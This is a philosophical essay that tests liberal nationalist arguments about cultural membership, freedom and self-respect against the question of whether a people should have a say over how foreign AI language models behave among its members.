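# Cultural membership as a ground for a people's say over AI: the liberal nationalist arguments and how to test them

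## The dispute and the questions to ask of any claim

Liberal nationalism is the view that national cultures deserve political protection, within the limits of individual rights, because of what they do for individuals. Its main defenders are the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, the Israeli political scientist and former politician Yael Tamir, the British political theorist David Miller, and the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz. They value cultural membership, which means belonging to a group whose language, practices and institutions shape how one lives. Their usual opponents are cosmopolitans, who hold that individuals, not peoples or states, are the ultimate objects of moral concern, and that each counts equally wherever he or she lives.

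The two camps have mostly argued about borders, schools and official languages, but they can now also argue about language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. People use them to write letters, to do homework, and to work out what to say to a sister who has stopped calling. Most peoples use a model that somebody else made. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concedes in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that only a small number of countries can develop the most advanced models themselves. Does a people that uses someone else's model have a legitimate say over how that model behaves among its members? A say here means any recognised power of a people to influence that behaviour, from being consulted up to a veto.

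### The objection and the reply

Cosmopolitans argue that cultural membership does not give a people a say over AI. Only persons can suffer, choose, or live well or badly, so a people's interest in how a chatbot talks has moral weight only if it is an interest of its members. Norms that protect every individual equally already count that interest once for each person. Counting it again for the group would give the members of well-organised groups more than their share. Cosmopolitans conclude that the norms for AI should be the same for everyone, and that no people should have the power to change them.

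The argument matters most for people inside the group who want something different from AI than their leaders do. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, a report on OpenAI's plans for the United Arab Emirates, Semafor gave the hypothetical example of a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. A gay teenager in such a country could fairly ask how he has benefited from his nation's say over AI.

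Liberal nationalists need not reject the first step of this argument. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, hold that a group can prosper without its members being any better off. For example, an American moon landing may raise the world's admiration for the United States without benefiting Americans. They conclude that the moral importance of a group's interest depends on its value to individuals, which is nearly the cosmopolitan's own claim. Kymlicka (2006), in *Liberal nationalism and cosmopolitan justice*, goes further and treats the two positions as compatible, provided one separates moral cosmopolitanism, which is about who counts, from institutional cosmopolitanism, which is about what political bodies the world should have. The remaining dispute is over the step from equal concern for persons to the same norms for everyone. That step needs its own argument, since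 a school system can care equally about every pupil without teaching them all in one language.

Liberal nationalists reply that cultures matter because individuals need them. People choose how to live from what Kymlicka calls a context of choice, the options before them together with the beliefs that give those options meaning. On his account, they find it in a societal culture, which is usually territorial, rests on a shared language, and offers ways of life across public and private activity. Margalit and Raz write about encompassing groups, large groups with a pervasive culture, in which membership matters to the members' identity. They add that members' self-respect suffers when others despise the group. No individual can keep such a culture going alone. Applied to AI, the argument would be that if a system everyone uses wears away a people's public culture (the shared language, symbols,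 norms and understandings through which it conducts its common life), individuals bear the loss. A rule that checks each conversation for harm to the user could miss this loss every time. Showing that the people has a right to decide takes a further argument, about self-determination.

This reply weakens the objection by undermining the claim that norms protecting individuals one at a time have "already counted" everything, since some of what individuals need exists only when many people sustain it together. But the cosmopolitan can still accept that people need a culture and doubt that it has to be the one they were born into. She can even accept that they need that particular culture and deny that the group's representatives are the right people to protect it.

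She has to be careful, though, about where she finds her universal norms. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is sympathetic to the hope that language models could offer a nearly impartial moral standpoint, because they have no nationality or class of their own and are trained on arguments from many. He also warns that a model whose answers consistently appeal to rights, inclusion and tolerance may only reflect a recognisable outlook, perhaps "cosmopolitan liberalism", and that calling those answers unbiased would make one historically situated morality the standard for judging the others. This is a problem for anyone who treats today's chatbots as neutral, but not for a cosmopolitan who says that norms such as a prohibition on torture are correct wherever they came from.

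### Arguments made for states

The core texts date mostly from 1986 to 1995: Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Kymlicka's *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), Margalit and Raz's article (1990), Tamir's *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) and Miller's *On Nationality* (1995). They are about states and minorities, typically about who should govern a territory and what a majority owes to an indigenous people or to a national minority, meaning a historically settled people with its own societal culture inside a larger state.

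Margalit and Raz assume a world of states. Poorer countries were then invoking self-determination against economic domination by multinational companies, and Margalit and Raz expressly set those claims aside, though they thought their arguments were relevant to them. A people's complaint about a chatbot from a foreign company looks much more like the claims they set aside than the case they discussed. Kymlicka likewise writes, in *The Ethics of Membership in Multicultural Societies*, that he formulated his defence of multicultural citizenship for a world of nation-states. The debate around him still concerns nation-states. For example, Baycan-Herzog (2026), in *A Moderate Methodological Nationalist Critique of Multicultural Nationalism*, responds to his recent work on how majorities judge the minorities they live with.

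Hardly anyone seems to have applied these arguments to AI. Two legal scholars, Abiri and Towfigh (2026), make the clearest attempt in *Epistemic Subordination*. They begin with Kymlicka's observation that the state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities" and so disadvantages others. In their view, cultural and linguistic rights respond to this by creating institutions, such as minority-language schools, that don't have to follow the majority's assumptions. A minority school can choose its own books, but they argue that it cannot build its own large model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most minority languages have. So when the school adopts an AI system, it also brings in the majority's way of reasoning. They propose that the law regulate how models are trained.

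Abiri and Towfigh make good use of Kymlicka's premises, but their argument stops well short of giving a people a say over AI. They argue that something harms minorities and that law should respond, but not that the minority should decide how. Other critics of language models start from different theories. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Zuckerman 2025), for example, draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's account of how a hegemonic culture is built. Tamir's and Miller's work appears to have had no comparable treatment. Anyone who wants to base a claim over AI on liberal nationalism therefore has to supply part of the argument themselves, and should say which parts are new.

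### Where a model's conduct is decided

A say has to act on something, and people at several different points decide how a language model behaves.

The first decision is what text to train on. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts that text well. Abiri and Towfigh describe the result as overwhelmingly English-language and Western, and point out that in practice nobody can trace an answer back to a source in the collection. At this stage, a people might ask for more and better text in its own language.

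The developer then shapes the model's conduct with examples, ratings and written principles, a stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A people has an obvious reason to care who those evaluators are.

The written principles are the part that outsiders can read. Anthropic develops the chatbot Claude, which has users in many countries. During training, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a document Anthropic calls a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2023 version drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

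Once the model is finished, a business that builds a product on it adds standing instructions. A school might tell the model to answer in Estonian and keep to the syllabus. OpenAI describes this arrangement as a chain of command that includes its published rules (the *Model Spec*) and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, businesses building on its models, and users.

Law can apply to any of these points, but Abiri and Towfigh find that so far it mostly governs how companies use AI in particular settings, such as hiring or credit. Laws that do cover training have other aims. For instance, the European Union's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems, which Abiri and Towfigh read as a product safety standard.

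They also make a stronger claim that, if true, would make most of a people's options useless. They hold that post-training and deployment instructions change what a model produces but not its underlying way of knowing, so only intervening in how the model is built will help. Their example is Google's Gemini, which produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google instructed it to generate diverse images. One badly designed instruction to an image generator is weak evidence for a general limit. Two of the four technical remedies they recommend are also forms of post-training: a project to build cultural post-training data for Indian languages, and a redesign of the alignment process so that models represent the spread of human values. It is safer to conclude that some effects of the training text may survive later correction, and that we have to find out which ones do.

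OpenAI's February 2026 statement on localisation shows what a developer currently offers. Localisation means adapting an AI system to the language, law and norms of a particular place. OpenAI was then piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, and exploring pilots with other countries. Under "red-line principles" that apply to every deployment, OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for targeted exclusion or manipulation. For its own consumer products, it also says that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented." If a country's law forces an omission, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself.

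Three features of this arrangement bear on the dispute. First, OpenAI says it wants its systems to reflect "cultural norms and values", but the rule it gives is about facts, and much everyday moral advice is not a matter of fact. It is unclear how far a country's norms might shape an answer about caring for an ageing parent. Second, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars localisation from overriding any principle above the level of a "guideline", "except as it relates to legal compliance". A state can use that exception by legislating, but a national minority without a legislature cannot, however strong its cultural case. Third, OpenAI refines its rules through what it calls a "whole-of-OpenAI process", which takes in what its teams hear from people around the world. This falls short of a recognised right to be consulted, because the company chooses whom to listen to and how to respond.

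### Six questions, in order

Suppose a national minority's schools adopt an AI tutor, and the minority's elected council demands that it answer in the minority language unless a pupil chooses another. Whether the council has a good claim depends on the answers to six questions. Their order matters because we cannot judge evidence until we know what it is meant to show. For example, a survey showing that the tutor draws pupils towards the majority language does not count against the tutor until someone has explained what the pupils lose.

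1. What interest is at stake? It has to be an interest of persons, such as the pupils' range of options in life or their self-respect. The council's pride in hearing its language from a machine will not do by itself.

2. Why should the group decide? An interest can be real and still be safer with parents, with the central government or with an international body. Margalit and Raz ask whether the members' interest in their group's prosperity establishes a right to self-determination, and answer: "Certainly not, at least not yet".

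3. Who is the group, and who may speak for it? The council may represent all the speakers of the language, or chiefly those who earn their living from it. Some families may not regard themselves as members at all.

4. Does the AI system affect that interest? This is a question of fact, and philosophy cannot answer it. Pupils may be changing language because of the tutor, or because of employers and television, in which case altering the tutor would achieve little.

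5. What form of say answers the effect? A default language needs only an instruction from the school, while a demand for new training text needs the developer's cooperation and money. Looking back on his 1989 book, Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, accepted that the interest in a cultural context is "radically incomplete" as a guide to minority claims, since there is usually more than one way to respect it and other interests are in play. A strong interest therefore does not automatically earn a strong power.

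6. What limits the say? Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from decisions made by outsiders, from internal restrictions, by which a group limits the liberties of its own members. A default that any pupil can switch off is an external protection against a choice the developer made elsewhere. If the council went on to remove the switch, or had the tutor refuse questions about leaving the community's religion, it would be restricting its own children, and the cosmopolitan's objection would return with most of its force.

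## Does freedom depend on a secure culture?

The best-known interest that liberal nationalists appeal to is freedom. If people's culture is their context of choice, a state that lets it fall apart makes them less free. In *The autonomy argument for liberal nationalism*, the political theorist Alan Patten (1999) assembled this argument from the work of Kymlicka, Tamir, Miller and Raz, who also make other arguments. He then tried to show that the argument applies to far fewer cases than they thought.

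Patten asks whether protecting a culture can justify light burdens, such as a subsidy or a minor restriction on commerce or schooling. He sets aside governments that would suspend free speech for the sake of a culture, since virtually all liberals would oppose them. Suppose a country already divides money and opportunities fairly, and its government now wants to tax everyone to support theatre in the national language. Patten thinks the government owes taxpayers who care about neither the theatre nor the language a reason grounded in an urgent liberal priority. Much of what a people might ask of an AI system would also impose only a light burden. Making a school's AI tutor answer in Welsh by default would cost somebody money and might annoy some pupils, but it wouldn't take away anyone's basic liberties.

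### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from the liberal commitment to autonomy. For Raz, liberalism upholds the value of being in charge of one's own life. Kymlicka stresses that people must also be free to reconsider how they live, so that a man who took over his father's farm at twenty can decide at forty that it was a mistake.

The second step is that nobody is autonomous without meaningful options. Raz did the most work on this, in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he asks what range of options is enough. According to the political theorist Tomer Perry (2014), in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka's Liberal Multiculturalism*, Raz requires control over serious matters as well as trivial ones, and options that differ from one another and are good enough to be worth having. Someone who can choose only among violent deaths has no real choice. Raz also sets a higher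 standard, on which a person's options over a lifetime should let him exercise every capacity that humans have an innate drive to use. Perry finds this too demanding, and the argument about culture doesn't depend on it. The argument does depend on Kymlicka's point that options have to fit a person's beliefs about value, so that a nearby monastery, for example, adds nothing to the choices of someone who sees no point in prayer.

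Kymlicka's main contribution is the third step, that a culture supplies both the options and the beliefs about their value. We all work out what is worth doing by looking at the lives around us and learning what they are worth from the people who raise us. A girl in Reykjavik can decide to become a novelist because Iceland has publishers and readers, and she grew up among people who think writing novels is a good way to spend a life.

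The last step of the argument is that, if these claims are right, the state has a good reason to protect the culture. Kymlicka concludes that special measures for minorities can have a place in a liberal theory of justice, and Raz concludes that cultural groups have a moral claim to respect and to prosperity. Raz also applies the argument to immigrant communities scattered among the majority, while Kymlicka's later work mostly limits it to societal cultures.

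Kymlicka also explains why outsiders should share the burden. In 1989 he treated a secure culture as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something everyone needs whatever they want from life. In *Culture, Context and Equality* (2013), Ashcroft reads him as relying on the distinction between choices and circumstances. People don't choose the culture they are born into, so a person whose culture is weak has a disadvantage she did not cause, and a liberal egalitarian will want to correct it.

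Raz says in *Multiculturalism* that political philosophy is valid, if at all, for conditions "here and now", and that it also applies to similar situations elsewhere, though we cannot say exactly where it stops applying. This leaves room for applying his conclusions to AI, but anyone who does so has to show that a foreign chatbot affects people's options in something like the way a dominant majority does.

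### What may change and what must last

In *Liberalism, Community and Culture*, Kymlicka separates a culture's character from its existence, because protecting everything in a culture would require the state to protect it from its own members. A culture's character is the norms, values and institutions that a community has at a given time, including its churches and political parties. Its existence is the continued life of the community as the setting in which members make their choices. In Quebec's Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, French Canadians rapidly changed their schools, politics and religious life. Kymlicka thinks this transformed their culture's character but never threatened its existence, whereas Canada's aboriginal communities did face extinction or assimilation against their will. On this view, a people has no complaint just because its young members pick up new opinions from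 a chatbot.

The philosopher Eamonn Callan, in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, finds the distinction too crude. He compares Quebec with China during the Cultural Revolution. The same Chinese community existed before and after the upheaval, so if only its survival matters, nothing important was ever in danger. But Chinese institutions of every kind broke down, and the people who lived through this had no working society in which to make plans. Quebecers did, because their institutions were sturdy and flexible enough to keep the peace while almost everything else was changing. Callan concludes that some of a culture's content must last as well.

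Kymlicka's later notion of a societal culture largely meets this objection, since it ties the context of choice to lasting institutions such as schools, media and an economy. But these institutions need enough people to run them. Spinner-Halev (2016), in *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, estimates that a societal culture probably needs at least a million members, though Kymlicka gives no number. A people of eight thousand cannot staff a university or offer many careers in its own language. This is awkward for Kymlicka because his leading example in 1989 was indigenous peoples, many of whom are very small. He replies that weakened cultures can recover under the right conditions, and that no state should be able to weaken a minority and then refuse to help it because it is too small. The second reply is a good argument about fairness, but it does not show that a very small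 group can provide a full context of choice.

Callan also worries that liberals can condemn the wrongs in this example without mentioning a right to culture. Canadian settlers and governments took aboriginal people's land, broke treaties with them, and used schools to force them to assimilate. Any of these wrongs would narrow a person's options. Callan finds no explanation in Kymlicka's first book of what aboriginal Canadians would still lack if they had full liberty and good schools. One possible answer is that a school has to teach in some language, and it isn't a good school for children who don't understand that language. Culture would then be part of what we already mean by educational opportunity, but Callan thinks nobody has yet properly explained how the two fit together.

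### Living on fragments

In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepted that our options get their meaning from culture, but denied that a single culture has to supply them all. Drawing on an essay by the novelist Salman Rushdie for his picture of the modern self, he argued that meaningful options can reach us as "items or fragments from a variety of cultural sources". A nurse in Rotterdam might get her religion from Suriname, her politics from a Dutch trade union and her ideas about romance from Korean television, and it would be strange to call her less free than someone who got all three from one culture. Waldron also warned that real communities do not come "ready-packaged", and that their allegiances include old hatreds as well as traditions.

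Kymlicka answers that this sort of mixing happens within a societal culture. An Irish-American who eats Chinese food and reads Grimm's fairy tales to her children is enjoying what the diverse English-speaking society of the United States offers, not moving between cultures. That seems right about the food and the fairy tales, but Perry asks how a national culture broad and thin enough to take in nearly anything can also guide its members across the whole range of human activities. A culture that can absorb Grimm can presumably also absorb much of what a chatbot brings with it.

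A related objection is that everyone may need a culture without needing the one they already have. Margalit, himself a liberal nationalist, raised this against Kymlicka in a 1994 article with Moshe Halbertal. If a majority overwhelms a minority's culture, and the minority's members can join the majority, they have a context of choice again, even if they never wanted this one.

The usual reply is that having options nearby differs from being able to use them. Patten distinguishes two senses of "access" to a culture. In the weaker sense, the culture is present where you live. In the more demanding sense, you also have the abilities, identity and beliefs about value that let you take part fully. Many francophones in Quebec are surrounded by English-speaking North America but don't speak English, don't think of themselves as anglophones, and see little point in some of the things anglophones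 prize. Moving into that culture would be very difficult and disorienting for many of them, and impossible for some. So counting the options in the neighbourhood or on the internet cannot show that a people has lost nothing.

### Does it have to be one's own culture?

The reply about access shows that changing cultures is hard, but not that people have a claim to keep their own, since a government might instead help them switch by paying for language classes. Kymlicka eventually responded by appealing to identity as well. He wrote in 2001 that either culture could in principle satisfy a person's interest in autonomy, and that her identity determines which one should. Identity is a separate ground, with difficulties of its own.

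The philosopher Helder De Schutter, in *The Liberal Linguistic Turn*, thinks this concedes too much. If the freedom argument needs an outside consideration to pick the culture, opponents can bring in others, such as equality or a well-functioning democracy, and these often favour the majority's language. He points out that the French revolutionaries agreed with today's multiculturalists that language shapes what people think and choose. In a 1794 report, the Abbé Grégoire concluded from this that France should wipe out its local dialects to free their speakers from a narrow world.

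De Schutter argues instead that freedom depends on a person's own culture in particular. By adulthood, people have made choices from a particular set of options, and those choices make sense only while the options remain. For example, a woman who has spent thirty years writing satirical songs in Breton could learn French if the authorities switched her whole town to it, and she might even translate the songs. But the jokes depend on turns of phrase and local history that her new audience wouldn't know, and nobody would be waiting for the next song. De Schutter calls this a loss of world, and he thinks people can only ever partly repair it.

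This is the best answer to Margalit and Halbertal, though it fits some lives much better than others. The songwriter's neighbour, who repairs boat engines, could continue his work in French with far less trouble. De Schutter doesn't measure how much of an ordinary life depends on its language, and it is hard to see how he could without empirical research. He is also writing about people who have a new culture imposed on them. A town whose inhabitants gradually switch to French of their own accord may end up in the same situation, but nobody has forced the change on them as the authorities did on the songwriter.

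His argument also weakens over time. A newborn has made no choices yet and could grow up in any language, as adoption shows. De Schutter replies that children need parents, and that parents can hardly guide a child through life except by passing on the words, songs and expectations they know. That reply covers the next generation but not the great-grandchildren. A modern Dutch speaker could not follow fifteenth-century Dutch, yet no generation in between lost its freedom. Brussels went from mostly Dutch-speaking to mostly French-speaking in about a hundred years, and De Schutter thinks such a shift can leave everyone with a full context of choice throughout. He concludes that the argument protects living people and their children but cannot by itself rule out slow change, which may even be desirable if the reasons are good enough.

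### Does it have to be a whole culture?

Perry agrees that people choose within cultural contexts, but he sees no reason why the context should be as large as a nation.

Perry distinguishes two things that Kymlicka might mean. The first is that nothing outside our societal culture can have meaning for us. Perry thinks this is false, and asks us to imagine Egyptians who take up baseball in a country where nobody recognises it as a sport. They will have trouble finding a pitch and people to play with, and their friends may laugh at them, but they can still see what is good about the game. The second is that we cannot help seeing new things through the culture we have. Perry accepts this. The Egyptians will shout at each other in Arabic and understand the game in terms they already know.

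But he doubts that we see everything through a single culture. Most people belong to several groups and draw on different ones for different choices. A devout Catholic near the border between France and Italy may have more in common with a Catholic on the other side than with most of her compatriots. Someone in a midlife crisis may have to draw on her whole way of life, but her profession or even a hobby group may give her enough context for a smaller decision. And if a woman is deciding whether to leave her culture altogether, that culture is unlikely to be what makes leaving seem sensible.

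I expect a liberal nationalist to answer that a chess club can help you decide how to spend your evenings but can't teach your children or try you for theft.

Those things require institutions, and institutions have to work in some language. Perry partly concedes this. He says that people lose opportunities as fewer and fewer others speak their language, but he doubts that a language amounts to a comprehensive culture, because people with very different values can speak the same one. His objection therefore weakens claims about a nation's values more than claims about its language. A people that wants a chatbot to speak its language can point to jobs, courts and schools. If it wants the chatbot to give moral advice only from its own culture, it has to explain why its members need that one source when they already draw on several.

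### Patten's hard cases

Patten grants the first three steps for the sake of argument, without asking whether people need a culture. He then looks for situations in which the conclusion still doesn't follow.

One is a culture whose members put little value on autonomy. The standard example is the Pueblo in the southwestern United States, who in the recent past restricted their members' freedom of worship. Patten says that meaningful options are only one condition of autonomy. People also need laws that protect them when they live in unorthodox ways, and an upbringing that teaches them to question what they are told. Without these, taxpayers would be supporting the culture for the sake of autonomy its members still won't have. Patten cites the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argued that liberals serious about autonomy should try to undermine such a culture. That inference is drastic,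 since a community can become more liberal without disappearing, as Quebec did. Still, a government that wants a chatbot to steer teenagers away from doubts about their religion can't defend the request by saying that culture makes people free.

The argument that freedom depends on a secure culture is weakest when a culture loses its distinctness. Patten imagines two cultures, Small and Big. In assimilation, members of Small gradually take on Big's beliefs about what is worthwhile, perhaps passing through a mixture of the two. In anomie, they stop having any such beliefs. Only anomie threatens their freedom, because people who assimilate always have some beliefs to choose by. Patten suggests that the depression and suicide in some indigenous communities of the Americas, after long exposure to European cultures, may be evidence of a slide into anomie. But many nationalists worry about assimilation,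 and Patten finds the positions of Kymlicka, Tamir, Miller and Raz on it unclear, because all four say that cultures may change freely but also support policies meant to keep them distinct.

Patten argues that the reply about access, that joining another culture is hard, doesn't work in these cases. Small is declining because its members are joining Big, so we can't explain what is wrong with the decline by saying that they are unable to join.

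Losing an option may not make people less free. Suppose most of a town starts driving to an out-of-town supermarket and the small shops close. People who liked the small shops have lost an option because of what their neighbours chose. Patten asks whether they are unable to use the new options or merely prefer the old ones. These shoppers understand the point of a supermarket, just as a Frenchman who dislikes the spread of American habits may understand them well enough. Patten says that such people are worse off but no less free. He admits that this is uncomfortable, because many people, including him, think that Scots may protect a distinct Scottish culture even though they could all manage as English people. He doesn't believe that freedom can be the reason.

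His line between "could not" and "would rather not" is less sharp than he needs it to be. A fifty-year-old might be able to learn the majority's language, but only by giving up her evenings for six years, and it is unclear whether that makes her unable or merely unwilling. De Schutter's songwriter also falls in between, because she can learn French but still can't have the life she had built.

Patten thinks the liberal nationalists' argument is strongest when people clearly could not adapt. He describes a Welsh speaker who is unable to learn English while Wales is rapidly becoming English-speaking. As her neighbours switch to English, she will find it harder to get a satisfying job, practise her religion, follow politics and have a rich family life. He agrees that she may well have lost freedom, and that her loss could justify supporting Welsh.

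He then asks how often this happens. The change has to be fast and deep, and it has to affect most people but not everyone. In Wales it took decades. About half the population could speak Welsh in 1901, and about 15 per cent spoke nothing else, so most Welsh speakers were already bilingual. By 1971, 20.8 per cent could speak it and only 1.3 per cent spoke nothing else, which is about one Welsh speaker in sixteen. Patten infers that when many people knew only Welsh, they had plenty of bilingual neighbours to deal with, and that by the time Welsh had become rare, hardly anyone was stranded. The figures support him on how many people were at risk, but we can learn little from them about how bad it was for those who were. Patten also notes that national averages hide large differences between regions.

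Even where somebody is stranded, Patten doubts that protecting the culture is the right response. The policy might impose small burdens on everybody for generations to spare a few people, often elderly, a serious loss that will end with them, and the burdens might add up to more than the loss. He knows that this argument is broadly utilitarian and that many philosophers reject such sums. His comparison with computers, which also left some people behind, is a better argument. Hardly anyone thinks that governments should have prevented the computer revolution for their sake, though it may well have been right to offer them training. Similarly, a government could leave the language unprotected but make sure that the Welsh speaker has an interpreter at the hospital.

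### What is left, and Patten's later view

The claim that people need a culture still stands. Waldron and Perry hardly dispute it, but they do dispute how large and unified that culture must be. The freedom argument also supports help for communities sliding into anomie and for people who cannot join the culture around them, and De Schutter extends it to adults whose lives a forced change of language would spoil. The argument gives children a claim to grow up in a language that the adults around them speak. It does not show that a culture should stay distinct when its members are choosing to change it or leave it.

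For AI, this means that how a change happens matters more than its direction. Suppose a welfare office closes its counters and sends everyone to a chatbot that works badly in the minority's language. A pensioner who speaks only that language is in the position of Patten's Welsh speaker, and the freedom argument gives her a strong complaint. Her bilingual grandson, who chats with an AI system in the majority language because he likes it better, has lost no freedom. If enough of his friends do the same, she may have fewer people to talk to, but neither his freedom nor hers would be enough to justify stopping them. Whether AI systems actually move people from one language to another is an empirical question.

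There may be other reasons to protect a distinct culture, and Patten finds one of Miller's especially promising. Miller argues that a national culture is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they help to maintain it. Everyone in a town might want the small shops to survive but still drive to the supermarket, because one person's shopping makes no difference. They could then have reason to accept a common rule. This coordination argument works only if most members want the culture to last.

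Patten later developed a different basis for cultural rights, which is fairness. He doesn't treat them as rights to a culture's success, though that view is tempting because, as his paper *Cultural Success* observes, a person attached to a culture naturally wants it to flourish. His book *Equal Recognition* (2014), which Callan considers the most important contribution to the field since Kymlicka's, argues that citizens should have a fair opportunity to decide how to live, so the state has a strong but not absolute reason to be neutral between their different ideas of a good life. Callan explains this with one of Patten's own examples, public sports facilities. A town that builds football pitches because most people like football should also provide something for those who like other sports, in rough proportion to their numbers and the cost, but it needn't build an ice rink for three keen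 skaters.

A town could also stay neutral by building nothing, but a state has to use some language because its officials have to speak and its schools have to teach. It can therefore be fair only by giving sizeable minorities a share. Patten thinks this matters most for preferences that people hold as members of a group they identify with, because they take it especially hard when those preferences are treated unfavourably. This argument gives a claim to the Scot who could live as an Englishman but would rather not, even though his freedom was never at risk.

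This claim is wider than the claim based on freedom, but easier to outweigh. Callan warns that a bilingual school competes for money with health care and with teaching for disabled children, and that it will often, and rightly, lose. The wider claim is also a claim to fair treatment by a state. A public school that adopts an AI tutor is choosing a language for a public institution, so Patten's principle applies fairly directly. A company that sells a chatbot to people at home has no citizens and no obvious duty to be neutral between its customers' ways of life. Anyone who wants to hold it to Patten's standard would first have to explain why it should be treated like a government.

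## Does self-respect depend on the standing of one's group?

A bilingual Scot may have every option that her English neighbours have and still mind when comedians present Scots as drunk and stingy. The freedom argument doesn't cover her complaint, because the jokes don't change her options. For cases like hers, liberal nationalists argue instead that people's self-respect depends partly on how others regard the groups they belong to. Margalit and Raz developed a version of this argument in "National Self-Determination", and Kymlicka later borrowed from it.

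### Encompassing groups

Margalit and Raz look for the features of a group that could make self-government good for it, rather than starting from a definition of a nation. To find them, they compare nations with groups that plainly have no claim to self-government, such as people who read fiction or the supporters of Tottenham Football Club. They identify six features and call a group that has all of them an encompassing group.

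The first feature is a common culture that reaches into many important parts of life. A nation's culture typically includes a language, a cuisine, styles of building, music, dress and holidays, though no single item is essential. Fiction readers lack this feature because they share only a pastime. The second is that people who grow up in the group take on its culture, which shapes the careers they consider, the leisure they enjoy and what husbands and wives expect of each other. They can move away and acquire another culture, but Margalit and Raz describe the change as slow, painful and rarely complete.

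Third, membership depends partly on mutual recognition. A man is Irish partly because other Irish people regard him as one of them, whereas anyone can join the fiction-reading public without other readers' recognition. Fourth, membership is one of the main facts by which people identify each other and themselves. Whether a group has this feature varies from place to place. In some countries you could know your doctor for years without learning whether she reads novels, while in others talking about the latest novel marks people as members of the intelligentsia. Margalit and Raz think football cultures differ in the same way. Tottenham supporters might therefore have this feature in some places, but they would still lack a culture that covers most of life.

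Fifth, membership is a matter of belonging, not achievement, so someone can be an Irishman without the effort it takes to be a good one. Sixth, the group is too large for all its members to know each other, so they use symbols, ceremonies and special words to recognize fellow members.

Margalit and Raz admit that all six features are vague and come in degrees. They think groups themselves are that vague, and they aren't drafting a legal test.

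### Belonging and achievement

The argument about self-respect relies heavily on the fifth feature. Stiff fingers or a run of bad reviews can threaten a woman's sense of who she is if it rests on being a concert pianist, but not if it rests on being Estonian, because she can't fail at that. Margalit and Raz conclude that identity is more secure when it doesn't depend on accomplishment, and that this security is particularly important to people's well-being. They accept that accomplishments also play a part in how people see themselves.

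Margalit and Raz present this as common sense and cite no studies. It is plausible, but belonging also exposes people to contempt they can do nothing to answer. If critics mock the pianist's playing, she can practise or give up the piano, but neither will help if they mock her for being Estonian. Contempt for groups is therefore worse than we would expect from Margalit and Raz's point about security alone.

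The security is also unevenly spread. In Margalit and Raz's view, belonging requires acceptance by other members, so people whom the group rejects are at best marginal members. They think someone who absorbs a culture while growing up and is then refused full membership has a much poorer chance of a rewarding life. So a group can give most of its members an identity they need not earn while denying it to the children of immigrants or to a gay son.

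### Contempt and decline

Margalit and Raz connect a group's fortunes to its members' lives in two ways. First, when a culture decays or others persecute it, its members have fewer and less attractive options, which is close to the freedom argument. Second, they hold that people's dignity requires others to respect the groups that matter to their identity and not to subject those groups to ridicule or hatred. On their view, nobody should have to live where contempt for her group is part of the common culture. They allow that both connections may be no more than brute facts about our world, and that people could have been different.

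Cultural decline and contempt for a culture's members don't always go together. A minority can have full theatres and a successful press in a country where people often joke that its members are stupid. Another minority's folk songs can be popular with tourists even though no child speaks the language any more. Subsidising theatres won't stop the jokes, and tourists' admiration won't teach children the language, so the two problems need different remedies.

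The argument is limited because membership is only one source of self-respect. Margalit and Raz add that some groups are pernicious because they exploit people or persecute other groups. The case for protecting such a group is weaker and may disappear.

### Whose interest is it?

Margalit and Raz hold that a group's interests cannot be reduced to those of its members. Their moon landing example showed how a group can gain when its members don't. A large decline in a nation's fortunes may also have little effect on its people, as when a former great power loses influence abroad but its citizens live much as before. Margalit and Raz add that, other things being equal, the fortunes of a large group matter more than those of a small one, because a group's interests have moral weight only through their effect on individuals.

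This answers the cosmopolitan's worry about counting members twice, because the group adds no weight beyond that of its members. But a rule that protected chatbot users only from personal insults would still allow a joke about Scots, since the joke names no particular Scot.

The cosmopolitan can accept this without giving up much, by adding a universal norm against demeaning any group. Margalit and Raz have given her a good reason to add it, but they haven't yet shown that Scots should have authority over how a chatbot talks about Scotland.

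In a footnote to their article, however, they say that membership of encompassing groups, and the prosperity of those groups, is intrinsically valuable. They therefore deny that their approach is individualistic in Raz's sense, on which only individual goods have value in themselves. This seems to conflict with the claim that groups matter morally through what they do for individuals. One way to reconcile the two is to compare group membership to friendship. Friendship is good in itself and not just useful, but it is good for the friends, and nobody supposes that it has claims of its own against both of them. A cosmopolitan could accept group membership as a good of that sort. Kymlicka avoids the problem because, according to *The Value of Cultural Belonging* (2010), an article on his first book, on his theory groups are not independent sources of moral claims.

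### How people feel treated

If dignity is what matters, people's feelings are hard to ignore. Margalit and Raz give considerable weight to whether people feel at home or alienated, respected or humiliated, but they don't trust these feelings on every question. Outside observers may judge the danger of future persecution better than the minority that fears it. But those observers must also predict how the minority will react to its situation, and its feelings are among the facts they need to consider. A group that believes it is being persecuted may suffer many of the ills of persecution even if nobody is persecuting it.

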